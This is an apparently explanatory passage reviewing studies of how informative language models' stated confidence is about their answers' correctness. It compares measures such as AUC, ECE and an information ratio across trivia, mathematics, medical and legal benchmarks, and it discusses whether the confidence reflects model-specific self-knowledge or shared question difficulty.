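Before training, neither model's stated confidence was very informative about which mathematics or multiple-choice answers were right. After training, it was fairly informative, and accuracy barely changed except for Llama on MMLU-PRO. Calibration improved in every case, but it can improve while confidence becomes hardly more informative. On TriviaQA, Llama's ECE fell by more than half while its ratio and AUC hardly changed.

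GPT's ratio on TriviaQA rose from 0.05 to 0.27, far more than Llama's rise from 0.13 to 0.16, but the increase probably overstates GPT's improvement. When Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT on mathematics alone, its ratio on TriviaQA rose from 0.05 to 0.11 even though its AUC fell from 0.75 to 0.71, meaning its confidence had become worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The most likely reason is that the trained model spread its confidences over more of the fixed bins, which had previously merged many of its answers. Some of the gain after trivia training presumably has the same cause. AUC also rose after that training, from 0.75 to 0.83. Because AUC does not depend on the bins, this suggests that the rest of the gain is real.

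The training targets were based on agreement among ten samples, which had an AUC of 0.79 for GPT and 0.80 for Llama on the trivia test questions. Stated confidence requires only one reply, and after training its AUC was at least as high as that of agreement for GPT but lower for Llama, at 0.74.

All of these values come from question sets that are harder than the originals, because Steyvers and colleagues removed many questions on which all ten samples agreed. This lowered the accuracy of Llama's most common answers on TriviaQA from 0.88 to 0.72, and of GPT's on GSM8K from 0.46 to 0.23. It also slightly lowered the AUC of the agreement score in every case. Nobody has published the ratios for stated confidence on the full sets.

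### Unfamiliar questions and a different task

The versions trained on all three training sets had smaller and less even gains on the three sets not used in training.

| Test | GPT ratio | GPT ECE | Llama ratio | Llama ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.08 → 0.19 | 0.10 → 0.18 | 0.06 → 0.06 | 0.08 → 0.18 |
| MetaMedQA | 0.10 → 0.13 | 0.23 → 0.18 | 0.02 → 0.10 | 0.27 → 0.09 |
| LegalBench | 0.01 → 0.07 | 0.33 → 0.20 | 0.03 → 0.05 | 0.34 → 0.08 |

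TruthfulQA is the exception. Both models became less calibrated on it, and only GPT's confidence became more informative. Both models already answered about 80% of these questions correctly, so stating high confidence did little harm. Training on questions they mostly got wrong plausibly taught them to state low confidence, which didn't suit this easier set.

Steyvers and colleagues also trained the models on a second task, in which the model sees two questions and picks the one it is more likely to answer correctly, without stating a number. Training on one task did not improve performance on the other, in either direction. For GPT, training on comparisons changed the ratio for stated confidence from 0.07 to 0.05 on TruthfulQA, from 0.10 to 0.08 on MetaMedQA and from 0.01 to 0.03 on LegalBench. If a model judged its chances on each question and then either stated or compared them, improving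 one skill should improve the other. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the models learn the two tasks as separate routines, although the failure to transfer could also mean that the training mostly taught each output format.

Training GPT on both tasks together raised its AUC on all three unfamiliar sets, compared with training on stated confidence alone. The ratio also rose on MetaMedQA, from 0.13 to 0.19, but on TruthfulQA it fell from 0.19 to 0.14 while the AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.76. The paper describes the two measures as showing the same qualitative pattern, which is true of most of its comparisons but not of the one on TruthfulQA.

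### Four small models on factual questions

Cacioli tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, in compressed versions that ran on a single graphics card. Each model answered 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions at seven temperatures, for a total of 224,000 answers across the models. He registered the analysis in advance for three of the models and added Gemma later. Some sentences in his paper still describe results from before he corrected the marks, so the figures below come from the corrected tables, at a temperature of 1.

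| Model | Ratio, TriviaQA | AUC, TriviaQA | Ratio, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Base | 0.300 | 0.847 | 0.145 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 0.263 | 0.833 | 0.157 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 0.206 | 0.792 | 0.085 |
| Gemma-2-Instruct | 0.151 | 0.760 | 0.108 |

The four models rank in the same order by ratio as by AUC on both sets of questions, so the ratio, the newer measure, did not help in choosing among them. Cacioli accepts that the AUC would have supported the same conclusions.

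The models' ranking depends on the questions. According to the abstract, Gemma is the least informative model on both sets, but in the table, Mistral has the lowest ratio on Natural Questions. Every model had a lower ratio on Natural Questions than on TriviaQA, and Mistral's fell by more than half. Llama-3-Base's ratio of 0.30 therefore applies only to the set of trivia questions on which it was measured.

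The ratio also varied by subject within TriviaQA. All four models had their lowest ratios on science and technology, from 0.079 for Gemma to 0.256 for Llama-3-Base. Three had their highest on popular culture, while Llama-3-Instruct had its highest, 0.350, on sports. Gemma's ratio on popular culture was 0.275, more than three times its ratio on science and technology. A user who relied on Gemma's overall ratio of 0.151 would trust its confidence too much on science and technology and too little on popular culture. The cause of these differences is hard to establish because the table does not give accuracy by subject and the remaining grading errors may be more common in some subjects than in others.

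Temperature had less effect on the ratio. Accuracy fell for every model as temperature rose, but between temperatures of 0.3 and 1 the ratio varied by only 0.009 for Mistral, 0.016 for Llama-3-Instruct and 0.027 for Gemma. For these three, lowering the temperature would produce more right answers without much changing how well the confidence identifies the wrong ones.

Llama-3-Base was the exception. Its ratio varied by 0.103, and its confidence became more informative as its accuracy fell. One possible reason, which Cacioli did not test, is that a higher temperature makes a model produce more low-probability words. These words lower the confidence signal and often make the answer wrong, so the signal helps identify errors caused by the higher temperature.

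### Answering only when confidence is high

An informative confidence signal should help a system decide when to withhold an answer. Cacioli tested this by dropping the less confident half of each model's TriviaQA answers. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the accuracies he reported.

| Model | Accuracy, all answers | Accuracy, kept half | Accuracy, dropped half | Share of right answers lost |
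|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Base | 47.8% | 74.0% | 21.6% | 23% |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 58.4% | 82.8% | 34.0% | 29% |
| Gemma-2-Instruct | 62.7% | 80.1% | 45.3% | 36% |

Llama-3-Base gained 26.3 percentage points, Llama-3-Instruct 24.4 and Gemma 17.4. The paper doesn't state Mistral's gain, but its reported rank correlations are possible only if the gain was between about 18 and 24 points. The paper still contains a sentence from its older version saying that Mistral benefits most.

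The four models rank in the same order by ratio and by gain, so the rank correlation is 1.00. This is weak evidence for two reasons. Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, so chance alone would produce this match about 4% of the time. More importantly, the ratio and the gain come from the same answers and the same signal. Splitting the answers into a more confident and a less confident half is a coarser version of the eight bins that Cacioli used for the ratio. This split alone gives ratios of 0.21 for Llama-3-Base, 0.19 for Llama-3-Instruct and 0.10 for Gemma, roughly 70% of the full value in each case, so the two rankings could hardly have differed much. A stronger test would calculate the ratio on one set of questions and the gain on another.

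The gain also depends on accuracy, because a less accurate model has more room to improve. If their confidence had been perfect, Llama-3-Base would have gained 47.8 points and Llama-3-Instruct 41.6. Llama-3-Base gained more points, but Llama-3-Instruct achieved a larger share of its possible gain, 59% compared with 55%.

Someone choosing a model for this purpose would care more about final accuracy than about the gain. Llama-3-Instruct has the highest final accuracy, at 82.8%. Gemma has the lowest ratio, but its final accuracy is six points above that of Llama-3-Base, which has the highest ratio.

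### Self-knowledge or knowledge of which questions are hard

A model's confidence could be informative because the model can assess its own knowledge, or because some questions are hard for every model and look hard. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) distinguishes confidence, which belongs to one model and its response, from difficulty, which belongs to a question in relation to a population of solvers.

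Suppose two models each answer 500 easy questions and 500 hard ones. Each gets 90% of the easy questions and 30% of the hard ones right, and states a confidence of 0.9 on easy questions and 0.6 on hard ones. Both have a ratio of 0.30, the same as the best of Cacioli's models. But swapping their confidences would leave both ratios unchanged, because each model's confidence predicts the other's mistakes as well as its own.

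The chain rule for information separates the two sources. If D is the difficulty of a question, then:

I(Z;B,D) = I(Z;D) + I(Z;B|D)

The first term on the right is the information that difficulty alone gives about correctness. The second is the information that confidence adds once the difficulty is known, and it is zero in the example. Neither Steyvers and colleagues nor Cacioli estimated the second term, so their ratios could reflect either term.

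A subject's fame could act as a cue to difficulty that all models share. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared models' confidence with the fame of the person or thing in a question. Models tended to rate their confidence at 5 for famous entities and 3 for obscure ones. GPT-4o's confidence correlated more with fame (0.31) than with whether the model had known the fact (0.21). Among obscure entities, however, confidence was unrelated to fame but had a correlation of 0.13 with knowing the fact. That correlation accounts for only about 2% of the variation, but fame can't explain it.

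### Twenty models compared

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, looked for the part of confidence that is specific to each model. They use "individuated metacognition" to mean a model's ability to judge, without attempting a particular question, its own chances of answering it correctly, beyond any signal that models share.

The study tested 20 models, from older ones such as Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its six benchmarks covered general knowledge, academic subjects, law, scientific programming and two levels of mathematics, with 421 to 1,000 questions each. The models answered yes or no, rather than giving a number, when asked whether they could solve a problem, usually without helpful context such as a Wikipedia passage. On every benchmark except law, models that had solved a problem with the context were also asked whether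 they could have solved it without it.

Moran and Whiting first tested whether the models rank questions by difficulty in the same way. Two models can agree on the ranking and still give different answers if one says yes more readily. Moran and Whiting therefore used the tetrachoric correlation, which assumes that a model says yes when a hidden continuous signal passes that model's own threshold, and estimates how closely two models' signals agree. On general knowledge, a single shared factor explained about 55% of the variation in the models' confidence. The results were less simple for academic subjects and law. The method's assumptions failed on mathematics and programming, so Moran and Whiting treat those results as exploratory.

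In the second analysis, Moran and Whiting tested whether the more confident of two models does better on a question, which is closer to what a user choosing between models would want to know. For every pair of models, they compared the difference in confidence on each question with the difference in performance, using Kendall's tau, which is 0 when there is no relation and 1 when the two differences always rank the questions in the same order. The average tau was 0.037 on general knowledge, 0.025 on the harder mathematics set and 0.072 on the easier one.

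Even these small values can arise when stated confidence carries no information about particular questions. A model that always outputs "no" when asked for its confidence, and always fails, looks well calibrated next to a better model that outputs "yes". When Moran and Whiting compared only models with similar overall accuracy, the relation between confidence and correctness disappeared on every benchmark except the easier mathematics set.

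They also shuffled the questions separately for each model, keeping each confidence with the mark for its answer. The difference in confidence between the two models predicted the difference in their performance better in the shuffled data than in the real data, except again on the easier mathematics set. This is probably because both models face the same question in the real data, so anything both confidences reflect about its difficulty cancels out in the comparison. If so, most of the useful signal in their confidence must be shared.

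Finally, they chose one or two models for each benchmark, asked each model the same confidence question 20 times, and used the fraction of "yes" answers as a graded confidence score. They compared this score with the average of all the models' yes-or-no answers.

| Benchmark | Model | AUC, its own confidence | AUC, average of all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.62 | 0.75 |
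| General knowledge | GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Academic subjects | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Law | Gemini Flash | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Easier mathematics | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Harder mathematics | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Programming | Llama 3.1-70B | 0.59 | 0.66 |

The group predicted each model's success about as well as the model itself did, or better. A model's confidence can therefore have an AUC well above 0.5 and still be a poorer guide to its performance than other models' predictions. This result alone doesn't prove that the models lack self-knowledge, because averaging many models also removes quirks that a single model repeats every time.

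### The exception for mathematics

On the easier mathematics set, higher confidence from one model than another did predict better performance, even when the two had similar accuracy. Moran and Whiting traced this to pairs in which only one model had been trained in step-by-step reasoning. The median tau was 0.129 in those pairs, and the relation was not statistically significant when both or neither had this training. When asked only whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often solved it first and then reported how that had gone.

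Moran and Whiting don't count confidence that comes from a trial solution as metacognition, because their definition excludes attempting the question. The distinction matters less to a user, because such confidence is still informative, although it takes as much computation as an answer. The ratio doesn't separate the two kinds of confidence either. Both studies that calculated it used confidence given with an answer, so anything the model worked out while answering could have contributed to that confidence.

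That difference limits how far the results carry over, because a yes or no given before an attempt leaves out both finer grades of confidence and whatever the attempt reveals. Moran and Whiting restrict their conclusion to yes-or-no questions, which is narrower than their title. The results could also reveal only a limited amount of individual self-knowledge. As *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) points out about models' predictions of their own behaviour, self-knowledge can only help to predict what varies from one model to another, and on general knowledge, one shared factor explained about 68% of the variation in which questions the models got right.

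### Evidence for something beyond difficulty

There seems to be no published reply to Moran and Whiting, but *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) has results that suggest the opposite. It covers four models on nine benchmarks and rates each question's difficulty for a model by how many of the other three solved it. Among questions with the same rating, stated confidence still tended to be higher on successful attempts than on failed ones, with an average AUC of 0.74. If confidence reflected only this measure of difficulty, the AUC would be 0.5.

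Three other models are a rough gauge of difficulty, though, since they allow only four ratings. Two questions that all three failed may still differ in difficulty, and a model might detect this from the wording. Still, the result makes it unlikely that shared difficulty is the full explanation. The result may also be compatible with the findings of Moran and Whiting, if attempting a question gives a model information about its own chances that it doesn't have beforehand.

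A model's confidence can reflect something specific to that model without reflecting whether its answer is right. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open-weight models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. On topics left out of the training, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.73, compared with 0.04 for stated confidence before training. But on questions unlike the training data, the trained models mainly predicted how consistently they would choose the same option.

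Consistency and accuracy usually go together, because a competent model is consistent when it knows the answer. But a model can also consistently pick the same wrong option. One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, was far too confident in many such answers to medical questions. On the medical questions, its confidence correlated 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. On arithmetic, where the test questions were closer to the training questions, the correlation with accuracy was 0.99.

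Steyvers and colleagues trained models to state their confidence, using targets based on how consistent the models' answers were. These models could reach a ratio of 0.27 on trivia by stating low confidence when their answers vary, and still be highly confident in the mistakes they make every time. The ratio is an average over all answers, so it doesn't show which kind of error the models state with high confidence.

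### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published a value of this measure for a current frontier model. The newest model with a published value is GPT-4.1-mini, from April 2025. The survey by Liu and colleagues, including Steyvers, mentions meta-I and RMI only as proposed alternatives to measures from signal detection theory. Studies of newer models have used other measures, and these studies show why this one would be hard to apply.

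*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) tested whether five GPT models could judge if invented patients were more likely to have an Alzheimer-type disorder or cognitive problems caused by depression. Each model gave 108 answers that could be right or wrong. The AUC was 0.92 for GPT-5, 0.79 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.64 for GPT-5-nano, but GPT-5 made only about six errors, so its figure is very uncertain. GPT-5.5 made no errors, so its AUC was undefined, as the ratio would have been, though its confidence still varied with the strength of the evidence. Using either measure on such a model requires questions hard enough that it makes a good number of errors.

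Harder questions don't always give a clear result. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six models to identify a teenager's answer and state their confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o tended to state higher confidence when their answers were wrong. The ratio can't show this reversal. Claude Fable 5's confidence had a correlation of 0.12 with correctness over 324 answers, which corresponds to about 0.01 bits if the relation is roughly linear. With so few answers spread over four bins, chance alone would add about 0.007 bits to the estimate.
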